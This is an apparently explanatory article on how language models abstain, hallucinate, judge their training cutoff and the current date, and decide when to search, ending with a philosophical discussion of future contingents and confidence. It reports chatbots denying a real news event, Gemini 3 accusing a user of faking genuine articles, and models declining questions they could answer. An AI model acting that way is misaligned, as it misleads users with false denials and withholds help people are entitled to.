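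Models differed most on invented entities, with scores from 0.11 to 0.93. They did best on removed values, averaging 0.68, and worst on obscure facts, averaging 0.40. Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on post-cutoff events and obscure facts (correlations of 0.82 to 0.95), but none of these had a clear relation to performance on removed values. Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on removed values, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on removed values. With fourteen models, this is only suggestive. Still, developers whose products answer from supplied documents should test for missing values directly rather than rely on results for invented entities.

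As a control, the researchers also put the missing values back. The models then answered correctly 99.2% of the time, so their restraint on the blanked documents was not a general habit of refusing. The other three groups have no such control, so a model that declined to discuss any little-known person, real or invented, would get a perfect score for restraint on the invented ones.

To check the sorting program, Şenol and colleagues had two coders independently label 560 replies without knowing which model had written them. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41, rising to 0.67 when judged only on whether the model had held back or given a plain answer. The program also understated restraint by 0.14 on average, and by less for Claude models than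 for the others, which widened Claude's lead. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, because under the human labels the four Claude models still took the top four places, though in a different order, and no model moved more than three places.

In a separate turn, the researchers asked models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, with instructions to report 0 if they had not given an answer. Models reported 0 after 7% to 80% of their abstentions, depending on the model. Most models that ignored the instruction gave a 1, as though the scale were yes or no. Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku tended to give values like 0.95, which plausibly meant that they were 95% sure they should abstain. A model that says "I don't know" has given no answer, so the confidence it then states is not a probability of being right. An earlier version of the score included these numbers, and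 dropping them lowered one model's calibration by 0.23 and raised another's by 0.15.

### How often leading models guess

EHQ-3000 leaves out most of the strongest current models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis covers them with AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the "hallucination rate" as

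incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate's denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly, including those it guessed. A rate of 50% therefore means the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which may be a small share of the whole test. The rate also counts wrong guesses together with errors that came from something false the model had learned.

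In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis listed rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

A model with a low hallucination rate isn't necessarily the better choice. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives an estimated breakdown of each model's replies. Carbon's row follows from its net score and hallucination rate. Opus's row is rougher because it combines a net score at maximum effort with the model's 66% accuracy at a different effort setting. It implies a hallucination rate of about half.

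| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Under the threshold rule, Opus scores higher for users whose confidence threshold is below about a third, and Carbon scores higher for everyone else. Opus is therefore the better choice for a pub quiz, and Carbon for checking a legal citation.

The rate can't always be compared over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The firm then replaced many of the questions and removed those that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse. Other publishers also use the phrase "hallucination rate" for different measures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company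 changed to 2% the same afternoon (Fortune, 2026), far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported for the same model.

### Telling a flawed question from one's own ignorance

A model that declines to answer should also give the right reason, because the reason determines what to do next. The model should ask the user if the question lacks a detail, and search if it lacks a fact itself. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark that tests this with more than 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. Some have no unique answer, such as mathematics problems with a necessary number missing. Others have a definite answer that is hard to reach unaided, such as olympiad mathematics problems and facts that normally take several web searches to find. The model must either answer or give one of two labels, "Data Uncertain" for a fault in the question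 and "Model Uncertain" for a limit of its own.

Ren and colleagues score each label by F1, which combines how often the label was right when the model used it with how many of the relevant cases it caught. These are results for four of the eighteen models on the factual questions, without extended reasoning:

| Model | Answers right | F1, flawed question | F1, own ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2 | 67.4 |
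| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 69.8 | 4.0 |

All four models are fairly good at spotting a flawed question, but they differ greatly in admitting when they don't know something. In the last column, the scoring treats any answerable question that a model declines as one it could not have answered, so declining too often raises a model's score. This may explain some of the lead that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have over Gemini 3 Flash.

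Ren and colleagues also found that reasoning at length often makes models worse at recognising their own limits. With reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 78.9% to 80.0%, but its score for admitting its own limits fell from 84.8 to zero. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning leaves a model with a strong presumption that a solution exists, so when it fails to find one, it attributes the failure to the question. Reasoning made all five sizes of Qwen3 worse at recognising their limits on mathematics, but it made three of the five better on the factual questions, so it may help a model recognise that it lacks a fact.

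Requiring models to specify which kind of uncertainty applies doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, which was about the same when they could give only a general "I don't know."

### What a good reply contains

A model that says "this is not known" is claiming that nobody knows, not just that it doesn't know itself, and that claim needs evidence that people have looked and failed. For the Norfolk village the claim is false, and it does more harm than a bare "I don't know" because a user who believes it will stop looking.

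The reply should include any related facts the model knows and say where to find the missing one. For the village, the model could say, "I don't know the 1871 figure. Villages in that part of Norfolk mostly had a few hundred people at the time. The published census tables give the exact number, and the county archive can help you find them." A model can invent a related fact or a source as easily as a population figure, so naming a kind of record that certainly exists is safer than giving a page number it only vaguely remembers. If a value is missing from a supplied document, the reply should say that the document omits it, since another copy may include it.

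Names are harder to handle. Suppose a user asks what the Victorian botanist Edwin Tarrowby discovered. The name is invented for this example, but a model that has not seen it before can't tell whether Tarrowby is fictional or was a real curate who described two mosses in a county journal. The model therefore can't know whether it would be correct to say "There was no such botanist."

The chance that an unrecognised name belongs to a real person depends on how many of the names asked about are real. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the real people it is asked about and none of the invented ones. If 95% of the names in ordinary use are real, then unrecognised real names make up 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of all questions and invented names make up 5%, so an unrecognised name is real about 88% of the time. In a test where half the names are invented, the figure is about 29%. Training a model on such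 a test could teach it to deny that obscure people existed. The invented-entity group in EHQ-3000 has no real names, and Şenol and colleagues call for matched questions about real ones.

A good reply leaves both possibilities open: "I don't recognise the name Edwin Tarrowby. He may be too obscure for me to have learned about, or the name may be misspelt or made up. The International Plant Names Index lists people who have named plants, so you could check there." The model should leave out the nearby facts that helped with the village, because a paragraph on what Victorian botanists usually studied would suggest that Tarrowby was one of them. If the model has a search tool, it should search before replying. If it finds nothing, the name is more likely to be invented, but the county journal may never have been put online.

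## Events after the training data ends, and knowing the date

Many answers depend on when the question is asked. To say how old King Charles III is, a model needs his date of birth, which appears many times in its training text, and today's date, which cannot appear there. Temporal grounding is a model's understanding of the current date and of how its knowledge relates to that date.

### Three periods

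Suppose a model's knowledge cutoff is the end of January 2026 and someone talks to it on 5 December 2026. These two dates divide events into three periods:

- **Before the cutoff.** The 2024 US presidential election falls here.
- **Between the cutoff and today.** The congressional elections of November 2026 fall here.
- **After today.** The 2028 presidential election falls here.

When a model's training text describes both the 2026 and 2028 elections as future events, the model needs today's date to tell whether either has happened. On 2 November 2026, it would be right to say that the congressional elections were undecided. A week later, the same reply would be wrong, even though the model had not changed.

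Chat applications usually supply the date in the system prompt. Anthropic does this for its Claude apps, according to its *System Prompts* (2026), but those prompts don't apply to the API that other companies' software uses to access Claude. If that software leaves out the date, the model has to guess it.

### Why the cutoff is blurred

People go on writing about an event for years, so a model knows less about events shortly before its cutoff. For example, text that stops in January 2026 contains more than a year of writing about the 2024 election but only a few weeks about the events of early January. One of Anthropic's older prompts allowed for this by telling Claude to answer questions about events very close to its cutoff but to warn that its information might be limited.

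The developer's date also describes what the training text contained, and a model doesn't retain all of it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) located cutoffs by testing models. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept the 1,713 whose answers they judged unpredictable before the news broke. One question of this type is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly. The researchers also asked each model for its cutoff.

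| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

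The three dates for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, span nearly three years. Its own answer, September 2021, is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, so the answer may come from training text about older chatbots. Models' answers are generally too early. Of the 23 models whose developers state a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same date and none gave a later one.

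Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops occur because models are trained in stages, first on a large body of text and then on a smaller, later addition. That may be part of the explanation, but at least thirteen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may share a source of web text. The grades also depend on how willing a model is to answer. Claude declined 29% of questions before the first drop, 47% between the two and 95% after the second, and a model that declines a question it could have answered gets the same grade as one that lacks the fact.

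Models also differ in how often they decline questions about events after their cutoff. After their last measured drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and kept answering questions about events it had no information on.

### The year a model states and the year it assumes

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present in two ways.

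Their indirect test uses verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next word. If "was" and "were" are more likely than "is", "are" and "will", the model treats 1960 as past. They repeated this for other years and defined the model's implied current year as the first one for which the past tense was less likely. For 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by 10 months on average. It was exactly right for four models, too early for eight and too late for one, which is consistent with the idea that the last months before a cutoff have only a weak effect on the model.

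In the direct test, researchers asked OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, for the current year in ten different wordings at successive stages of its training. Before post-training, the answers varied with the wording, and the model's chosen year had a probability of only about 5%. After training on example responses, its answer was always 2023, with a probability of 50% to 60%. That was both the cutoff year and the most common year in the examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples and retrained the model, its answer became 2223. The year a model states therefore comes from post-training, perhaps without developers intending it, while the year implied by its verb tense comes from pretraining.

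They then tried to move both years at once.

| Change | Year the model states | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| Year given in the system prompt, 351 target years | Exact in 94.6% of cases | Exact in 1.7% of cases |
| Retraining on examples with shifted years, 8 targets | Within one year for all eight | Exact for one of eight |
| Editing parameters to change the stated year, 8 targets | Exact for all eight | Wrong by five years or more for all eight |
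| Editing parameters to change the tense-implied year, 8 targets | Stays at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

No method changed both the predicted tense and the direct answer. The researchers also found that the two depend on different internal mechanisms. In one OLMo 2 model, they could switch the predicted tense by altering a single direction of internal activity at the year's position in the text, but they found no consistent location for the direct answer.

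The 94.6% and 1.7% come from a model with about a billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to expect a year in its system prompt. Larger models did better, but unevenly. Qwen3.5-27B stated the target year every time, but its verb tenses matched that year for only 53% of targets. The targets also ran from 1900 to 2250, and it is reasonable for a model not to write as if it were 1900. In practice, the date in a system prompt is usually a year or two after the cutoff, and the small model's implied year could shift between 2019 and 2030. Still, a model might correctly state that it is December 2026 and then write that the November elections "will" decide who controls Congress. The study's results make this mistake plausible, but the study did not test for it.

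### What models say they know, by date

A model that knows the date must also judge what it knows about each period. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, the model chooses the right value, usually from four options. In a separate question, the options list each value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a guess. The accuracy figures leave out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27%.

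| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 located its cutoff well. Its claims to know facts stopped in the third quarter of 2024, the quarter in which its accuracy fell and its stated cutoff lies. It said it didn't know any of the 231 later facts used to measure accuracy. It was much worse at judging whether it knew individual facts from before the cutoff. It chose the right value for 75% of the ones it said it didn't know.

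Qian and colleagues conclude that such models hold more knowledge than their answers show. But part of the gap may be reasonable caution. Recognising a share price among four options is easier than producing it unaided, and users rarely supply options. A 75% chance of being right is also too low to justify answering at a confidence threshold of 0.9, though at a threshold of 0.5, abstaining on these facts would be over-abstention.

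Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance for periods after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated knowledge of periods up to early 2023. On LLMLagBench's news questions, its knowledge extended well into 2023. A measured cutoff therefore depends on the subject, and this model's knowledge of headlines seems to extend later than its knowledge of monthly statistics.

The researchers also told models to assume an earlier date and predict figures that were already in their training data. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but did not remove its knowledge of the outcomes. This is a problem for anyone who tests forecasting on past events.

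A better prompt can make the pretence more consistent. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to act as if its knowledge ended before certain historical events, then asked whether the events had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, its answers fitted the pretended date 72% of the time. This rose to 90% when the model first restated the cutoff and recalled relevant facts with their years. Restating the real date before answering might also help in ordinary conversations, but they did not test this.

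### Estimating the date

A model without today's date can still estimate it. Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff at the end of January 2026, and Anthropic's prompt for it dates from 16 April. Suppose people use such a model evenly for a year from mid-April. The average time between the cutoff and a conversation is then

2.5 months until release + half of 12 months = 8.5 months

The average conversation therefore takes place in mid-October 2026. A model that assumed it was still January would always be wrong, because the gap is at least two and a half months.

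Under the same assumptions, about 71% of the conversations take place in 2026 and 29% in 2027, so 2026 is the best guess for the current year. About 45% take place after the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, so a model that isn't given the date should treat it as almost as likely as not that those elections have happened.

Real use is not so even. If people keep using the model for two years, the average gap grows to 14.5 months, while heavy use just after release shortens it. A model that relies on its own guess about its cutoff should also move its estimate later, because models tend to place their cutoffs too early.

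If a user asks what year it is and the system prompt contains the date, the model should answer from it. Otherwise, the model could reply, "It's probably 2026, judging by where my training data ends, but I can't see today's date. Your device should show it." Replying "I have no way of knowing" would be over-abstention.

### Why "no record" does not mean "it didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid.

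Missing information can be good evidence that an event did not happen, but only if the model would probably have the information had it happened. Suppose that, before checking its memory, a model gives some major event a 50% chance of having happened. Bayes' rule then gives these results, with invented figures for the chance of a record:

| When the event would have happened | Chance of a record if it happened | Chance that it happened, given no record |
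|---|---|---|
| Years before the cutoff | 99% | 1% |
| Weeks before the cutoff | 40% | 38% |
| After the cutoff | 0% | 50% |

A model would have no record of an event after its training cutoff whether or not the event happened, so the lack of a record shouldn't change its estimate of whether it did.

The user's question is also evidence. Foreign forces rarely capture presidents, so a model might start with a probability of 1% that they had captured Maduro since September 2024. But people are far more likely to ask about such a capture if it has happened. If they are a hundred times more likely, the question alone raises the probability to about 50%. People also ask about rumours and hoaxes, so the true ratio may be lower, but even a ratio of ten gives about 9%, which is easily enough to justify a search.

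Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture. It suggested that the reports probably came from misinformation and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". CJR calls the answer technically accurate because of that date. This seems generous, since the date qualifies only the claim about his office, not the denial of an invasion. But CJR is right that such a reply can do harm by persuading users that accurate news has misled them.

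One of the two mistakes behind the failure was the decision not to search. When Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Developers are unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the system that decides when to search. Far more coverage was also available by then, which may have affected that decision. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and the Tow Center took this to mean that the system gave the question fewer resources.

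The denial was also a mistake. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have said, "My information ends in September 2024, so I wouldn't know about this. A news site will have the latest."

Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the date. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to the model, said it had denied that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and he had left its search tool off. When he showed it news articles, it responded that he had faked them. It agreed that the year was 2025 once he turned the tool on.

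A model whose training data ends in 2024 should expect to be in use in 2025, and should expect genuine articles from that year to describe events it doesn't recognise. Gemini 3 treated the unfamiliar events as signs of forgery, although a real article would also have contained them.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including earlier versions, which show how the company's instructions about later events have changed.

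| Date of prompt | Model | Main instruction about events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from today |
| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never call reported events unverified or rumours |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Neither agree with claims about later events nor deny them |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Also tell the user that web search can provide newer information |
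| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | State clearly that answers about current affairs may be out of date |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Also say "I don't know" instead of guessing a name, figure or web address without any basis |

All these versions keep the comparison with a well-informed person from the cutoff month talking to someone from today. The comparison fits well because such a person would know that time had passed and that they had missed some news.

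The rule against denying later events would have prevented ChatGPT's reply about Maduro. But refusing to confirm or deny any later event is too cautious if taken literally, because some claims are nearly certain and others are absurd. If a user mentions that the United States held congressional elections in November 2026, Claude has good reason to accept it, since the law required them. The prompt's wording has become more flexible. In May 2025, it stated that Claude "can't know either way" about later events, and by January 2026 this had become "often can't know". The June 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic shortened considerably, applies the rule only to claims that Claude can't verify without search.

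In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the September 2026 line about guessing covers facts of any date, so it applies to the Norfolk census figure as much as to recent news.

Since 2025, the prompts have given a "reliable" cutoff, which can be earlier than the end of the training data. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was the end of May 2025, whereas Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that the training data ran until August. The gap of about three months allowed for the small amount of text about the most recent events. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer date is less cautious, unless Anthropic has found a way to make up for the shortage of text about the last few months before the training data ends.

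Anthropic also puts some facts into the prompts. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 states that Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024. The election came before the model's stated cutoff of January 2025, so the company presumably doubted that Claude would reliably recall or use the result. The Opus 4.6 prompt still included this statement in February 2026.

The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about an event after the model's reliable cutoff, which Anthropic gives as the end of May 2026. According to the notice, which Willison (2026) quotes in an August post, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt tells Claude that it knows this only from the notice, and that it should confirm the suspension if asked and check for newer information when it can search. This works better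 than a general rule of neutrality because it gives Claude the fact, its source and a reason to check for updates.

The published prompts contain less about when Claude should search. Willison asked Claude about the missing parts of its prompt, and it replied that the instructions for web search were in separate blocks that Anthropic doesn't publish. The Tow Center found that AI companies in general don't disclose what makes their systems search.

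Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Meta includes the current date in the system prompt of its Llama 3 models. Given only a date, a model must work out what it implies, and their experiments with verb tense suggest that models can fail to do so. Anthropic's longer instructions state more of these implications.

### When to search

A model should search when the answer may well have changed since its cutoff. Suppose an answer changes at random, once every *T* months on average. The chance that it still holds after *m* months is then e^(−*m*/*T*). With the average gap of 8.5 months:

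| Question | Average time between changes | Chance that the old answer still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The village's population in 1871 | It never changes | 100% |
| Who holds a certain office | 4 years | 84% |
| What a certain subscription costs | 1 year | 49% |
| The latest version of a certain program | 1 month | Under 0.1% |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the model should look up the office-holder even if it was certain of the name at its cutoff. A search usually takes seconds, so it is often sensible at lower thresholds too.

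A model's confidence in a fact is a poor guide to whether it needs to search. ChatGPT's training text must have named Maduro as president of Venezuela many thousands of times, which is good evidence of who was president in September 2024 but not in January 2026. Whether to search should depend on what kind of fact the user wants and how much time has passed since the training data ended. A question that conflicts with what the model remembers is another reason to search, because the user may have heard about a change.

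A model should interpret an empty search result as carefully as it interprets having no memory of an event. If a user describes an earthquake that supposedly destroyed a capital city last month, the absence of any report is strong evidence against the claim. But if the earthquake supposedly happened twenty minutes ago, the news may not have reached the search index, so the model should say that it can't find any reports yet.

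### When to take the user's word

Without a search tool, the model should normally accept a user's date that falls after its training cutoff, because people have little reason to lie about the date and some time will usually have passed since the cutoff. If the system prompt gives a different date, the model should usually prefer that one, since the application can read it from a clock. A date before the cutoff can't be right, so the user has made a mistake or is describing a hypothetical.

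A model should provisionally accept most of what users say about recent events. If a user says that their town elected a new mayor last month and asks for help with a letter of congratulation, the model should write the letter. Explaining its training cutoff wouldn't help, since the user knows more about the election than it does. If more depends on whether the claim is true, the model can make its answer conditional: "I can't confirm that the tax rules changed in October. If they changed as you describe, you would owe about £300 more, but it's worth checking the official guidance before you pay."

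The model should be more doubtful when a claim contradicts something settled before its cutoff, would do serious harm if false, or would lead the model to provide something it would otherwise withhold. A user who says a named person was convicted of fraud last week may be right, but if the model repeats the claim as fact in an article, it could spread a libel. It should ask for a source or search for one, and attribute the claim to the user until it has one.

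## Whether a question about the future already has an answer

A model given today's date can infer that nobody has voted yet in the 2028 presidential election. It is less clear whether "Who will win?" already has an answer that nobody knows, or has no answer until the vote. Philosophers have argued about this since Aristotle, whose example was a sea battle that might happen tomorrow. The dispute matters for forecasts because assigning a 70% probability seems to require a statement that could be true.

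### The sea-battle argument

Statements about the past and present must be true or false, according to Aristotle, in *On interpretation, chapter 9*, but for statements about particular future events "the case is altered". The argument for treating them differently starts by supposing that they are the same:

1. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is either true today or false today.
2. If it is true today, nobody can now prevent the battle.
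3. If it is false today, nobody can now bring the battle about.
4. So the battle is either unavoidable or impossible, and the same goes for everything else that might happen.

The first premise applies bivalence, the principle that every statement is true or false. The conclusion is fatalism. "Unavoidable" here means fixed by everything that has happened so far, rather than true by logic alone, like 2 + 2 = 4. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the admirals still have a choice must reject a premise. Diodorus Cronus, a philosopher of the next generation, accepted that only what is or will be true is possible.

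The second premise can look like a simple mistake. It is certain that if there will be a battle, there will be one, but it doesn't follow that if there will be a battle, it is certain to happen. Aristotle draws a similar distinction between saying that whatever is must be "when it is" and saying unconditionally that whatever is must be.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a better argument for the second premise, taken from Richard of Lavenham, an English logician writing in about 1380. Suppose there will be a battle tomorrow. Then it was true yesterday that a battle was two days away. Nobody can change the past, so nobody can now change that truth. But that truth implies that there will be a battle tomorrow, so there has to be one.

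Lopes dos Santos (2023) points out in *Temporal truth and bivalence* that scholars have never agreed on what Aristotle's argument was. On the most natural reading, Aristotle gives up bivalence for statements like the one about the battle but still holds that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not. He therefore keeps excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" is always true. But excluded middle seems to bring bivalence back, because if there will be a battle, then surely "There will be a battle" is true, and if there won't, it is false. Anyone who wants to keep excluded middle without bivalence has to reject that inference.

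### What each reply gives up

Most modern replies picture time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and many branches for the possible futures. The logician Saul Kripke suggested this picture in a 1958 letter to Arthur Prior, the founder of modern tense logic. A battle happens tomorrow on some branches but not on others. The table assumes that both outcomes are still open.

| Reply | What it gives up | "There will be a battle", today | "There will be a battle or there won't", today |
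|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz's third value | Bivalence and excluded middle | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Prior's "Peircean" *will* | That a false prediction can't come true | False | False |
| Prior's "Ockhamist" *will* | That truth makes an event unavoidable | True on some branches, false on others | True on every branch |
| Thomason's rule | Bivalence | Neither true nor false | True |
| MacFarlane's relative truth | Bivalence, and truth that is the same for every assessor | Neither, as assessed today | True |
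| One actual future | That truth makes an event unavoidable | True or false, depending on what happens | True |

Jan Łukasiewicz, a Polish logician, added "undetermined" to the values "true" and "false" in the 1920s and 1930s. In his system, the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts, and joining two undetermined statements with "or" gives an undetermined statement. So "There will be a battle or there won't" has the same value as "There will be a battle or there will be a battle". Prior objected that the first is plainly true today and the second isn't. Changing the rule for "or" doesn't help, because any rule based only on the values of the parts must give both statements the same value.

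Prior preferred to read *will* as "in every possible future", a reading he named after the philosopher C. S. Peirce. He thought that nothing today could make it true that a free person will choose one way tomorrow. On this reading, "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false while the matter is open. The third premise then fails, because a battle can still happen after a prediction of it was false.

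This view has consequences that are hard to accept. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, criticises a recent defence of it by the philosopher Patrick Todd. If a sea battle is happening today, Todd has to hold that someone who predicted it yesterday said something false, "even though there is a sea battle". He also has to distinguish "There will be no battle" from the negation of "There will be a battle", although hardly any English speaker would notice a difference.

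Prior's other sense of *will*, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is evaluated on one branch at a time. "There will be a battle" is true on a branch if that branch has a battle tomorrow, whatever happens on the others. This also answers Lavenham's argument. Nobody can now change whether the fleet left harbour yesterday. But "Yesterday, a battle was two days away" is about the past only grammatically. Its truth depends on what happens tomorrow, so it isn't fixed in the way the past is.

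This leaves open whether the prediction is true today, without reference to a branch. Ockham thought it was either true or false, because one branch is the actual future and God knows which. *Notes to Future Contingents* (Øhrstrøm and Hasle, 2024) records that an earlier version of Prior's system marked one branch as the actual course of events, but Prior dropped the idea from his best-known book.

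The way people ordinarily talk supports Ockham's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives the example of a spectator who says during a horse race that Frisco will win. Frisco does win, and a friend says, "You were right! It was true!" The friend doesn't mean that the win was inevitable. The usual objection to Ockham's view is that if several futures are really possible, nothing about the present could make one of them the actual one. This is a serious worry about what the actual future consists in, but nobody has shown the view to be inconsistent.

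The American logician Richmond Thomason does not single out one branch as the actual future. Under his rule, a statement is true today if it is true on every branch, false if it is false on every branch, and otherwise neither. Every branch either has a battle tomorrow or lacks one, so "There will be a battle or there won't" is true even if the branches differ and neither half is true. This is close to the usual reading of Aristotle. It also blocks the argument from excluded middle back to bivalence, because a battle on one branch does not make it true today that there will be one. That would require a battle on every branch. Critics find it odd that an "or" statement could be true when neither half is.

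Under Thomason's rule, the spectator's remark about Frisco was neither true nor false when the spectator made it. John MacFarlane accepts this for anyone judging the remark during the race, but not for anyone judging it afterwards. By then, every branch that runs through both the remark and the moment of judging contains Frisco's win, so the remark counts as true. The same remark can therefore have different truth values when judged at different times, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

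### What a 70% confidence is confidence in

Being 70% confident in a statement normally means being 70% confident that it is true. But on several of these views, a statement about an open matter is not true yet. Anyone who holds such a view, and knows that the battle is an open matter, can be certain that "There will be a battle" is not true today. Apparently, then, they should have zero confidence that there will be a battle and also zero confidence that there will not.

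*Will* can't mean "in every possible future". *Will done Better* (Cariani and Santorio, 2017) describes a colleague, Cynthia, who comes to work in one of two caps or bareheaded, depending on a random draw with equal chances. It is clearly reasonable to be one-third confident that she will wear the Warriors cap tomorrow, and odds of 1 to 2 are fair for a bet on it. If *will* meant "in every possible future", the reasonable confidence would be zero, because the draw could turn out otherwise.

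Assigning zero probability would also lead to bad bets and bad forecasts. Someone with no confidence in either result of a coin toss would give away a ticket that pays £1 on heads and another that pays £1 on tails, and so be certain to lose £1. A forecast of 0% for heads would have an expected Brier score twice as bad as a forecast of 50%.

If one future is already the actual one, the puzzle disappears, because 70% confidence that a sea battle will happen is ordinary uncertainty about a fact, much like uncertainty about whether one was fought far away yesterday.

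Cariani and Santorio keep part of this answer. They take *will* to refer to the one actual course of history, but allow that it may be indeterminate which possible course that is. Confidence in a prediction is then confidence about what happens in the actual course. MacFarlane finds the proposal intriguing but doubts that "indeterminate" has a clear meaning here, since everyone in the debate agrees that several futures are possible.

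Supporters of Thomason's rule can instead separate confidence in a prediction from whether it is true today. "There will be a battle" is true on some branches and false on others, and someone who is 70% confident in it gives the branches with a battle a weight of 70%. Cariani and Santorio object to such accounts mainly on linguistic grounds, but grant that the accounts are well placed to explain uncertainty about the future. In *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2023) use a similar separation to defend the view that all such predictions are false. They move "in every possible future" from the meaning of *will* to the rule for when an utterance is true.

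A different approach treats confidence as a belief about a probability. On this view, someone who is 70% confident that a battle will happen thinks its probability is 70%. The meaning of that belief depends on the kind of probability, as an example with two coins shows.

### Two coins

Suppose a fair coin will be tossed at noon, and the result is a matter of real chance. Another fair coin has already landed and is under a cup, where nobody has seen it. In *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, Cariani and Santorio use a toss like the first one to decide which cap Cynthia wears, and they consider 50% confidence permissible. 50% is just as reasonable for the coin under the cup. All six replies agree that "It landed heads" is already true or false, so a good account of confidence should give 50% for both coins.

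| What 50% confidence in heads might be | Coin to be tossed at noon | Coin under the cup |
|---|---|---|
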